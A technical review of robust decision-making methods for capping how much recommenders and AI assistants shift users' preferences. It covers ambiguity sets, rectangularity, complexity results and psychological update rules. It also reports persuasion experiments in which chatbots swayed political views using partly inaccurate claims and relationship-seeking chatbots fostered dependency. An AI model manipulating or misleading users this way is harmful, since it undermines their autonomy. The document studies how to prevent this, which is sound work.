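The vector P(s,a) lists the probabilities of the possible next states. We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 passes cut the error to a tenth. For a worst-case penalty, s would be the pair of users, and r would be the benefit minus the distance between them.

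The minimum in the equation is taken separately for each state, so a solution is correct only if the worst models chosen for the different states combine into a single model in the set. Rectangularity guarantees that they do. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the response to each action in each state independently. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary can choose independently for each state, but must choose the responses to all actions in that state together.

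Grand-Clément shows that this assumption is nearly unavoidable. If a set includes all mixtures of its members, it must be s-rectangular for the robust Bellman equation to give the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

Without rectangularity, even scoring a given policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. The proof Grand-Clément presents uses a system with only one action, so there is only one policy to score. Visits to one state earn a reward, and the adversary chooses transitions along the edges of a graph, with each row and column of the transition matrix summing to 1. The adversary minimizes the reward by making those visits as rare as possible, and they are rarest when the system passes through all the other states once before returning. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether the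 graph has such a tour, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is known to be NP-hard.

User models built from neural networks have too many states for exact dynamic programming. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a way to approximate the worst case. Before each action of a trained controller for a simulated robot, the method uses a learned model to simulate several possible futures. It shifts every predicted next state in the direction that lowers its estimated value, staying within a fixed radius. On a hopping robot with an altered torso mass, larger radii improved robustness up to about 0.075, but performance had declined again at 0.12. On a robot arm, the method did worse than the unmodified controller unless it cut off each simulated future at the point where several learned models disagreed. Taking a local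 worst case around a flawed model therefore did not by itself stop the planner from exploiting the flaws.

### Rectangular sets turn one person into several

It may be fair to assume that errors in different states are independent for a warehouse or a machine, but a person's responses are linked because the same temperament affects them all.

Suppose that over two steps a system moves each person's preferences by +k and then by −k, where k is 1 for some people and −1 for others but never changes within a person. Everyone's preferences end where they started, so with a baseline of no movement, a worst-case penalty on the final shift is 0. A rectangular set, however, lets the adversary choose k separately in each state. Since the two steps are different states, the adversary can use k = 1 at the first and k = −1 at the second, which moves preferences by +1 both times. The worst-case shift is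 then 2, even though neither model alone can produce it.

Grand-Clément gives a similar example with two states, in which the reward is 1 whenever the system stays in the same state. One model always leads to the first state and the other always leads to the second. If the system starts in the first state and γ = 0.9, the return is 10 under the first model, 9 under the second, and about 5 under the worst fixed mixture of the two. An adversary who alternates between the models makes the system change state at every step, so the return is 0.

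How much the rectangular set inflates the penalty depends on why people differ. Moods and circumstances change from one conversation to the next, so a set that lets responses vary over time may describe them well. But when people differ in a stable trait such as suggestibility, the rectangular set includes composites who trust the assistant completely in one state and defy it in the next. The penalty is still safe in that it is never lower than the worst case over the original people, but it can be much higher.

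Rectangularity also lets the adversary use different models for the actual user and the baseline user. The worked example has one state and three actions, so an (s,a)-rectangular set lets the adversary take the response to A from M3 and the response to N from M2. The penalty for a single suggestion becomes |2.5 − 0| = 2.5, the same as with mixed baselines, and the suggestion's score falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The penalty for doing nothing is still 0 because the adversary has to use the same response to N for both users. An s-rectangular set avoids the problem at first because the responses to all actions in a state must come from the same model. But once the actual user and the baseline user are in different states, the adversary can again take their responses from different models.

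Requiring the two copies to follow the same model brings the computational difficulty back. The response of a person in state x then appears in every pair that contains x, so the set of transition functions for pairs is not rectangular even when the original set was. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that computing minimal robust regret is NP-hard even on (s,a)-rectangular sets. This suggests that the difficulty is real, because regret, like a preference-shift penalty, compares two policies under the same model.

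Rectangularity can also remove the worst-case benefit of learning. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state, and the adversary decides which one at the outset. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, which earns 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin once and uses the outcome to choose the correct action from then on earns 4.29. But if a rectangular set also contains every mixture of its members, a policy without memory does as well as any other. An assistant optimised against such a set would therefore gain nothing in the worst case from learning, over months of conversation, how a particular user responds to suggestions.

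### Results from 2026 on sets beyond full rectangularity

Much recent work looks for sets that give the adversary less freedom and still allow efficient algorithms. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, give the adversary a budget κ in each state, shared among all the actions there:

$$\sum_a d_a\big(p_{sa},\bar p_{sa}\big)\le\kappa$$

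Here $\bar p_{sa}$ is the nominal prediction for action a in state s, $p_{sa}$ is the adversary's choice, and $d_a$ measures how far apart they are. In a user model, the more of the budget the adversary uses to exaggerate the response to repeated pushing, the less is left to distort the response to a single suggestion. Ho and colleagues solve such problems several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an MDP with no uncertainty.

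The best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to be random. For example, an assistant might make a suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise keep quiet, because always making it and never making it both have a worse worst case. Such a policy could be awkward to defend to users or regulators. The budget also doesn't restrict swaps between states, so the set still includes the person who moves by +1 twice.

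A finite list of models, such as M1 to M4, rules out such people because it assumes each person follows one model from start to finish. Scoring a given policy is easy, since we can run it under all four models and take the worst result. Finding a good policy is harder. Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard for finite sets of transition models.

They also correct a claim made in several earlier papers, including one by Kitamura, that gradient descent reliably solves such problems. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two models. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. But any small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one model raises it under the other. Gradient descent that starts at this policy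 therefore never leaves it. A recommender trained this way against two user models could get stuck on a policy more manipulative than necessary.

Capping manipulation is computationally no easier than penalizing it. For robust constrained MDPs, Kitamura and colleagues show that just determining whether any policy satisfies all the constraints is NP-hard, even for (s,a)-rectangular sets. A worst-case manipulation cap with same-model baselines avoids this difficulty because the baseline policy always satisfies the cap, but finding the most useful policy under the cap may still be hard.

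These results concern the hardest instances, and a designer with four models and a small set of candidate policies can try every combination. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent works if every policy has a single worst-case transition model. Designers can arrange this by letting the adversary choose any model but penalising distance from the nominal one. Gradient descent also works for r-rectangular sets, in which every response is a blend of r basic patterns and the adversary chooses only the patterns. Because the same patterns recur across states, such a set can keep some of the consistency of a real person, though nobody appears to have built one for preference change.

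### A ball around the predicted response

Another way to build the set is to keep one user model and include every response distribution close enough to its prediction. This is distributionally robust optimization, and its closest application to influence on people is in performative prediction, the study of predictive models that change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the field. In one of its examples, applicants learn what a bank's credit model rewards and change their payment patterns, so the correlations the model learned from old data stop holding. The field's central object is the distribution map, which gives the data distribution that results from deploying each possible model. In the basic setting, that distribution depends only on the current model and not on earlier ones, so this is a one-step version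 of the user-model problem.

The distribution map plays the role of the user model, and it can be wrong. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, protect against that error. Let φ be the settings of the deployed system, $P_\phi$ the predicted distribution of people's responses z, and ℓ(z;φ) the loss from a response. For a worst-case penalty, ℓ would be the preference-shift penalty. They allow every alternative map Q that satisfies

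$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_\phi\,\|\,P_\phi)=\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_\phi}\!\left[\log\frac{Q_\phi(z)}{P_\phi(z)}\right]\le\rho\quad\text{for every }\phi$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The radius ρ sets how much error the designer guards against. The worst-case loss is the largest expected loss over all allowed maps.

Searching through all those distributions directly would be hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown number μ:

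$$\max_{Q}\,\mathbb E_{z\sim Q_\phi}[\ell(z;\phi)]=\inf_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{\mu\log\mathbb E_{z\sim P_\phi}\big[e^{\ell(z;\phi)/\mu}\big]+\mu\rho\Big\}$$

The right-hand side uses only the nominal prediction. The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{\ell/\mu}$, which makes high-loss responses more common. Xue and Sun train a system by improving φ and μ in turn, holding the other constant each time. A simpler variant fixes a tilt α = 1/μ instead of the radius ρ and minimises the expected value of $e^{\alpha\ell}$. A larger tilt corresponds to a larger radius.

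In the earlier example, 98% of people shift by 2 beyond the baseline when the assistant pushes and 2% shift by 8, so the average penalty is 2.12. With a radius of 0.084, the adversary can raise the share of suggestible people from 2% to 10%. The dual formula reaches its minimum at μ ≈ 3.54, where each suggestible person counts about 5.4 times as much as anyone else, relative to the original prediction, and the worst-case penalty is 2.6. Pushing still scores 5 − 2.6 = 2.4, so this radius does not protect the minority. To protect them fully, the ball has to include a population made up entirely of suggestible people, which takes a radius of −log(0.02) ≈ 3.9. Xue and Sun suggest the same formula for choosing ρ when designers know only roughly how large a minority is, but warn that it may be too conservative. With a radius of 3.9, pushing scores −3 for everyone, including the 98% for whom the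 correct score is 3.

A KL ball also excludes any response to which the nominal model gives zero probability. If that model gives zero probability to a person shifting by 8, so does every model in the ball, however large the radius. Other distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, do not have this limitation. Xue and Sun discuss that extension but do not develop it.

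The same property is useful for a preference-shift penalty if a single ball is placed around the joint distribution of the actual and baseline users' responses. When the system does nothing and the two copies of the user share their chance events, the nominal model gives zero probability to any difference between them. Every distribution in the ball must do the same, so inaction still incurs no penalty. Separate balls around the two response distributions would bring back the mixed-baseline error.

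### The guarantee depends on coverage

Xue and Sun's main guarantee is that if the set contains the true distribution map, the true expected loss of any system is at most its computed worst-case loss. For a manipulation penalty, this would mean that the system shifts people no more, on average, than the worst case the designers calculated. The condition that the set contains the true map is called coverage, and the guarantee does not apply without it.

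A further result bounds how much a designer gives up by choosing the robust solution instead of the system that would have been best if the true responses had been known. Here coverage has to hold only at the robust solution itself. The loss is then at most

$$\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\ell\big]}+o(\sqrt\rho)$$

where the variance is that of the loss for the truly best system, according to the nominal model, and the last term becomes negligible as ρ shrinks. The corresponding bound for ordinary optimisation depends on the nominal model's largest error over all possible systems. That is a real difference for manipulation, because a user model's worst errors may well concern aggressive policies that a cautious designer would never deploy. Xue and Sun point out, though, that both formulas are upper bounds and may be loose, so comparing them does not prove that the robust solution is better.

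If the ball doesn't contain the true distribution, the bound gains a term that grows with the distance between the true distribution and the nearest one in the ball. When losses are bounded, a small distance therefore has a limited effect on the bound. Designers would still have to know that the distance is small, which is hard to establish when the baseline is a counterfactual.

### What the experiments found

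Xue and Sun tested the method on three problems. In the first, a classifier predicts who will default on a debt, using a public credit dataset with 14,878 people and nine features. Applicants can alter three of the features to look better. The nominal model assumes a responsiveness of 0.5, but in the widest case tested the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. As the radius grew, the classifier's loss became more even across this range. The method's worst-case advantage over the ordinary method was greatest when the responsiveness was most uncertain. When performance was measured by classification error instead of training loss, a radius of 0.04 beat the ordinary method at every true value from 0 to 1. But when the radius was large enough, the ordinary method had the lower loss, so designers have to find an intermediate radius.

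The second experiment more closely resembles a platform that has tried only a few policies. The designers observe how people respond to three deployments, which reveal how responsive two of the nine features are. More data from the same deployments would reveal nothing about the other seven. The nominal model treats those seven as unresponsive, while their true responsiveness varies on either side of zero. The ordinary method had the lower loss when the nominal model was right, but the tilted version did better in the worst case when the error could be moderate or large. A tilt of 0.5 gave lower classification error than the ordinary method across the entire range from −1 to 1.

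The last experiment tests a case where the average loss hides a higher loss for a minority. Xue and Sun generated 12,500 artificial people, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, such that no single linear rule could classify both groups well. Ordinary training had the lowest overall loss but the widest gap between the groups. Increasing the tilt raised the overall loss but narrowed the gap, even though the training data did not include group membership. The aim was to keep the minority's loss within 25% of the majority's, and an extra sample of 125 people with known group membership was enough to choose a tilt that came reasonably close.

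None of these experiments measured a change in preferences. People changed their features in a simple, known pattern, and the losses were prediction errors that a bank could eventually check. The hardest part to reproduce for a manipulation penalty would be the calibration sample of 125 people, whose groups a bank can look up. A platform would need to know how its users would have developed with a different feed, and it has no way to look that up.

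## Experiments on people: user-model families specified by experts

Psychologists have measured for decades how tastes respond to repetition, reward and time. An expert can use those measurements to build an ambiguity set without any data from the platform. The expert chooses psychological mechanisms that may apply, writes each one as a rule for how preferences change from one step to the next, and limits the rules' parameters to values that fit published experiments. Each permitted choice of parameter values is one user model in the set.

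### Three mechanisms as update rules

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) contains such rules for users of recommender systems. As before, $u_t$ is the user's preferences and $x_t$ is the item shown. The user's rating $r_t$ is the product of the two plus random noise.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In the rule for it, each item moves the person a fraction $\gamma_E$ of the way towards it, whether or not they enjoyed it:

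$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma_E\,(x_t-u_t)$$

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what turned out well and avoid what turned out badly. Here the change depends on surprise, $s_t$, which compares the rating with an average of past ratings, $\bar r_t$, that gives recent ones more weight:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma_C\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,x_t-u_t\big),\qquad s_t=\arctan(r_t-\bar r_t)$$

An item that is better than expected attracts the person, while a disappointing one pushes them towards its opposite, $-x_t$. (The paper's printed formula subtracts in the other order, which contradicts its own description, so the version here follows the description.)

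Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to its usual level after a change. The rule is a drift towards a fixed set of preferences $\bar u$, and the recommended item does not appear in it:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\gamma_A\,(\bar u-u_t)$$

The three changes can be added together. Curmei and colleagues prove that if the three weights sum to at most 1, preferences then stay within fixed bounds whatever the recommender does. Their rules suggest an ambiguity set made up of all user models whose weights $\gamma_E$, $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_A$ fall within chosen ranges, though the paper does not build one.

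The evidence for the three rules is uneven. Hundreds of experiments support mere exposure, though many used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them. In the conditioning experiment closest to a recommender, people chose between two simulated online shops that differed in things like price and delivery time. Research on conditioning describes behaviour rather than preferences, so Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that translating it into a rule about preferences is an assumption.

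Experiments with music, pictures and everyday objects provide evidence of hedonic adaptation. On 100-point scales, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. The longest of these experiments lasted less than a week.

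### From a measured effect to a range

The exposure figures come from an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised their ratings by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

To turn these figures into values of $\gamma_E$, suppose someone rates a kind of content 3, and exposure pulls them towards 7. A first step of 0.2 is 5% of that distance, so $\gamma_E=0.05$. A first step of 0.03 gives $\gamma_E=0.0075$. After 20 exposures, the predicted rise is 2.6 points with the higher value and 0.6 with the lower one. If the content were worth 2 points to the person and the penalty were 1 per point of shift, the content would be ruled out under the higher value but allowed under the lower one.

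The range should therefore span at least a factor of seven, and both ends come from a single experiment. After 100 exposures the predictions are 4.0 and 2.1 points, a much smaller ratio, because both people approach the same endpoint. The rule itself fixes how far people can change, so the range mostly expresses uncertainty about how fast they change.

Part of this range comes from differences in context. If a platform knew which of its recommendations were conspicuous, it could use one value for those and another for the rest, which would narrow the set of models. Uncertainty about earlier exposure is harder to remove. *The mere exposure effect for consumer products* (2013) points out that participants may already have encountered a product an unknown number of times, which makes the effect of further exposure difficult to determine. A platform has the same problem with anyone who joins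 as an adult.

### Opposite predictions for the same recommendation

Suppose Alice's liking for sport is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, her usual level is −0.5, and a recommender shows her a sports clip at 1. With a weight of 0.1, the mere-exposure model predicts that her liking rises to 0.1, while the hedonic-adaptation model predicts that it falls to −0.05. An expert who does not know which mechanism dominates has to keep both models.

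The conflict matters less when each model's penalty is measured against that model's own baseline. Under adaptation, Alice would have drifted to −0.05 without the clip, so the clip caused no shift and its penalty is zero. Under exposure, its penalty is 0.1. A model with only hedonic adaptation gives every policy a penalty of zero, so adding it to the set can never raise the worst-case penalty.

The experiments on songs and paintings suggest a stronger conflict, between satiation and exposure. Enjoyment fell while people listened or looked, and the recommendation itself causes this fall, called satiation. The adaptation rule does not represent satiation, because it predicts the same drift whatever the person sees. A satiation model would predict that repeating an item makes people like it less than they otherwise would, whereas exposure predicts that they like it more. Penalizing the absolute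 difference discourages both changes, but the signed penalty of Carroll and colleagues would discourage the rise and reward the fall.

### Checking the rules in simulation

Curmei and colleagues also simulated each rule to see whether its consequences were believable. Under the mere-exposure rule, preferences moved to the recommended item when the recommender kept showing the same item or always showed the one with the highest predicted rating. When the feed was random, preferences stayed near the middle of the space.

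Under conditioning, preferences oscillated when the recommender always showed its best guess. Liking grew until expectations caught up with it. A slightly disappointing rating then set off a collapse, which lasted until something else seemed surprisingly good. Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillations in the psychological literature, so either recommenders are a new kind of stimulus or the rule is wrong. Poor estimates did not cause those patterns, which persisted when the recommender knew the person's preferences exactly.

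One simulated recommender showed only items in the direction the person's preferences had just moved. When simulated users followed the mere-exposure rule, this drove their preferences round in circles, and the recommender beat a standard one on both engagement and diversity of consumption. A platform that judged recommenders by those two measures would have preferred it. A preference-shift penalty based on the exposure rule could in principle detect the problem, though nobody has tested this.

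Curmei and colleagues also criticise Carroll and colleagues for basing their simulated users on the theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it applies to people using recommenders. An expert who found the theory plausible could add it to the set as a fourth mechanism.

### What conversations with AI add

Recent randomised experiments have larger samples and more realistic treatments. Their control groups also show how similar people changed on average without the treatment, information that a platform's logs normally lack.

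*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. People spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. The average shift compared with a control group was 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. These figures could bound the size of a shift from one conversation and how fast it fades.

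The bounds depend heavily on the topic. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot promoting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports double-digit effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure and says roughly a third of the effect persisted for a month. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary use.

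The measured shifts also depend on the persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), randomly chosen laypeople shifted their partners' views by 4.7 points, and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted views, and estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods they tested would shift views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among opponents. A range measured with today's average chatbot could therefore be too low for a system that training has made more persuasive. Since the penalty exists to restrain such systems, the upper end of the range should come from the most persuasive conditions available.

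Most of these treatments last a few minutes, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, from cold and formal to warm and personal. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19.

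So repetition both raised and lowered liking within one experiment, as mere exposure and satiation would predict. Warmth also had a nonlinear effect, with moderately relationship-seeking versions producing the most attachment and the most extreme version producing less. A user model that multiplies the dose by a constant would be wrong at either low or high doses.

### What feeds add

Evidence on feeds covers longer periods and shows smaller average effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative ranking algorithms, most designed to reduce hostility between parties, lowered an index of that hostility by 0.027 standard deviations on average. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards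 the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where most use happens, so the effect of changing a whole platform could be larger.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 users completed about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

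A designer can use the chronological feed as a stand-in for a platform with no recommender, so this experiment estimates a shift from roughly an inaction baseline. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the control group kept the platforms' default ranking, so their estimate measures how much a redesign changes people relative to existing algorithms, but not how much those algorithms had already changed them.

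### Average effects and differences between people

An ambiguity set can represent either uncertainty about the average effect or real differences between people, and the two need different ranges. An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that one person in five moved by 47 and nobody else moved. The spread of answers in the treated and control groups gives some evidence about which happened, but different mixtures of people can produce the same answers.

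Adding participants to an experiment reduces uncertainty about the average shift but doesn't reduce the differences between people. In the earlier example, where 2% of users are suggestible, a huge experiment would establish the average shift of 2.12 almost exactly. A set of user models built from its confidence interval would then exclude the suggestible users' shift of 8.

Opposite shifts can also cancel in an average. If half of a group moves up by 5 points and the other half moves down by 5, the average effect is zero, but a penalty on each person's absolute shift is 5. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no average effect on polarization, but that result does not justify a penalty of zero.

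Some of the variation could arise even if everyone were equally susceptible. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people whose rankings of stocks were further from an AI's ranking moved more towards it, much as the exposure rule predicts. The same rule could explain why opponents moved more in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. If people started at 50 on average and opponents at 25, and everyone moved 19% of the way to full agreement, the average shift would be 9.5 points and the opponents' shift 14.3. The observed shifts were 9.4 and 15.2. A designer who attributed that whole difference to susceptibility would make the range of susceptibilities too wide.

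Personal traits have so far predicted susceptibility only weakly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion was only weakly and inconsistently related to the outcome. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation, but expertise in the subject did not reliably protect people. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, by contrast, people who rated their own expertise as low were more susceptible.

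Kirk and colleagues sorted people more directly, by how their responses changed over the month. About 45% came to like the chatbot more and to miss it more when the week's conversations ended, while 18% declined on both measures. Another 14% liked it more without missing it more. The remaining 23% missed it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency.

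Most of the 23% would probably have shown the pattern without a relationship-seeking chatbot, so a user model should not treat all of them as people whom such a chatbot makes dependent. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed the pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies a rise from about 21% to 25%. The other experiments offer less detail. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, say their sample was too small to test reliably for differences between people, although the effect seemed to come from Republicans and Independents.

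### From one conversation to a year of use

Extrapolation adds more uncertainty than the measurements do. For example, a person might have one conversation a week for a year, each causing a shift of 9.4 points, of which 40% remains after a month. At least three models fit that one-month follow-up but predict very different totals. If each shift fades at a constant rate and the shifts add up, the total levels off at about 49 points. If 60% of each shift fades and the rest is permanent, the person reaches the end of the scale before the year is out. If repeated conversations add nothing to the first, the shift never exceeds 9.4 points.

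In Kirk and colleagues' results, a single session exaggerated the lasting appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots but missed their effect on what people wanted later. After a month of use, people who had talked to these chatbots were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate group who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

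That inclination is close to what a preference-shift penalty is meant to measure. Most of the persuasion experiments instead measured attitudes, such as agreement with a policy. A person who learns that a policy is cheaper than they thought may support it more without any change in what they want. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, about a fifth of which were inaccurate, so a large part of the attitude change may have been a change in beliefs. Converting 9.4 points of agreement into a change in the preference vector $u_t$ requires a further assumption that the experiments do not bound.

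Experiments that record choices come somewhat closer to measuring changes in preferences. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured which products people chose, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour, such as signing petitions, separately from attitudes. A single purchase or signature still does not show that someone's tastes have changed.

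### When a mechanism is missing

Wider ranges cannot make up for a mechanism that the expert left out. Suppose a person's liking for some content starts at 0, a feed shows them that content, located at 1, for n steps, and a neutral feed located at 0 then replaces it for another n steps. If mere exposure moves them a fraction p of the way in the first period, it moves them the same fraction of the way back in the second. What remains is

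$$p\,(1-p)\le \tfrac14$$

This limit holds for every value of $\gamma_E$ from 0 to 1, the widest possible range, and it still holds if the expert adds hedonic adaptation with a usual level of 0. No model in the set therefore describes a person who moves to 0.8 and stays there. The worst-case penalty for the final shift would be at most 0.25, less than a third of the correct penalty.

The experiment on X suggests how this could happen. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that once the algorithm was off, users kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. Those accounts then kept supplying similar posts. A user model could reproduce this only if it included whom a person follows, which none of the three rules does. The evidence is not conclusive, because people had chosen their original feeds, so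 the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The exposure rule is wrong for some content because it predicts that repeating an item never makes a person like it less, provided they started out liking it less than the rule's end point. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) combined 268 estimated curves in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* and found that liking tends to rise with repetition and then fall. Reliable gains appear at about 10 presentations, according to *Headlines win elections*, but the effect reverses for some kinds of stimuli, especially at 30 or more.

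Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repeated exposure made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but did not change ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. The exposure rule predicts the largest gains for whatever is furthest from a person's current taste, so it would overstate the effect of showing people things they dislike.

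An expert can look for such gaps by checking whether any model in the set reproduces the results of an experiment that was not used to build it. If none does, a mechanism is missing or a range is too narrow. Curmei and colleagues recommend testing each rule against data from a working recommender but did not do so. Even if a set passes, it has been tested only on treatments already tried. Each mechanism added to repair a failure also makes the set larger and the penalty harsher.

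## Estimates from interaction logs: confidence regions and ensembles

A platform can also build the ambiguity set from its own records of what it showed people and what they did next. If the user model is a small table of probabilities, the platform can compute a confidence region, which is a set of tables that contains the true one with a stated probability. If the user model is a neural network, designers usually train several and use the collection as the ambiguity set. Both methods deal well with uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove, but some uncertainty about preferences would remain even with more of that data.

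### A ball around the observed frequencies

Suppose a person's liking for some content has five levels, and the logs contain 50 cases in which someone at the middle level received a certain recommendation. Afterwards, 10% were at the lowest level, 20% at the second, 40% still at the middle, 20% at the fourth and 10% at the top. Let $\hat p$ be these observed frequencies and p the true probabilities. The L1 distance between them is the sum of the absolute differences across levels, and an L1 ball contains every distribution within L1 distance ψ of $\hat p$.

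The radius comes from a bound on sampling error. Take any group of levels, such as the top two. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the group's observed share exceeds its true probability by more than ε is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where n is the number of observations. The L1 distance is twice the largest such excess over all groups, and S levels form $2^S$ groups. Adding up the chances of error gives

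$$\Pr\big(\|p-\hat p\|_1>\psi\big)\le 2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}$$

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of error the designer accepts, and solve for the radius:

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2^S}{\delta}}$$

The table uses five levels and 95% confidence. Probability moved from one level to another counts twice in the L1 distance, because one level loses it and the other gains it, so the adversary can move an amount of probability up to half the radius. The largest upward shift comes from moving probability from the lowest levels to the top.

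| Observations | Radius | Probability that can move | Worst average shift, in levels | Radius with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A hundred times as much data makes the radius ten times smaller. The baseline, doing nothing, has the same uncertainty. If the logs also contain 50 cases of doing nothing and the designer puts a separate ball around their frequencies, the worst-case difference between the two actions is 1.7 levels, even though the observed frequencies are identical for both.

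The last column corrects for the number of balls. A user model needs one ball for every pair of state and action, and if each of 50 balls has a 5% chance of missing the truth, two or three may well miss. The usual correction divides δ by the number of pairs, which widens each ball only slightly because δ is inside the logarithm. Adding preference states widens the balls much more. With 1,000 states instead of five, a designer needs about 5,400 observations of each pair, even before the correction, to get the same radius that 50 observations gave with five. If the old recommender never took some action in some state, n is zero and the ball for that pair contains every possible response.

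All of this assumes that analysts can see a person's level before and after. Analysts have to infer the levels from the clicks in the logs, and the radius doesn't account for errors in that inference.

### Likelihood regions

Another kind of region keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one does. If $n_i$ people ended at level i, the region is

$$\Big\{p:\ \sum_i n_i\log p_i\ \ge\ \sum_i n_i\log\hat p_i-c\Big\}$$

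which is the same as requiring $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le c/n$. For five levels and 95% confidence, large-sample theory sets c at about 4.7. With 50 observations, no table in the region is then more than 0.44 from $\hat p$ in L1 distance, compared with 0.51 for the ball.

The likelihood region can include responses that nobody has shown yet, unlike the KL ball that Xue and Sun use, because the two distributions enter the divergence in the opposite order. If none of the 50 people had reached the top level, the likelihood region would include tables that give that level a probability of up to 9%, and the L1 ball would include tables that give it 25%.

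*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) objects that likelihood sets need complex modelling and come with no finite-sample guarantee. For user models, likelihood sets have the advantage of not requiring a tabular model, since any model that assigns a probability to the logged clicks, including a neural network, has a likelihood.

### Smaller sets from Bayesian inference

Petrik and Russell argue that standard confidence regions are too large to be practical, and they propose two replacements. Both start with a prior distribution over tables, update it with the logs, and draw samples from the posterior.

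The simpler method uses the smallest L1 ball centred on the posterior mean that contains the required share of the samples. How much this helps depends on the prior. In Petrik and Russell's tests, the gain over the Hoeffding ball was slight on a standard benchmark with an uninformative prior and much larger in an inventory problem with an informative one. For a user model, the psychological experiments that experts use to set parameter ranges could supply such a prior.

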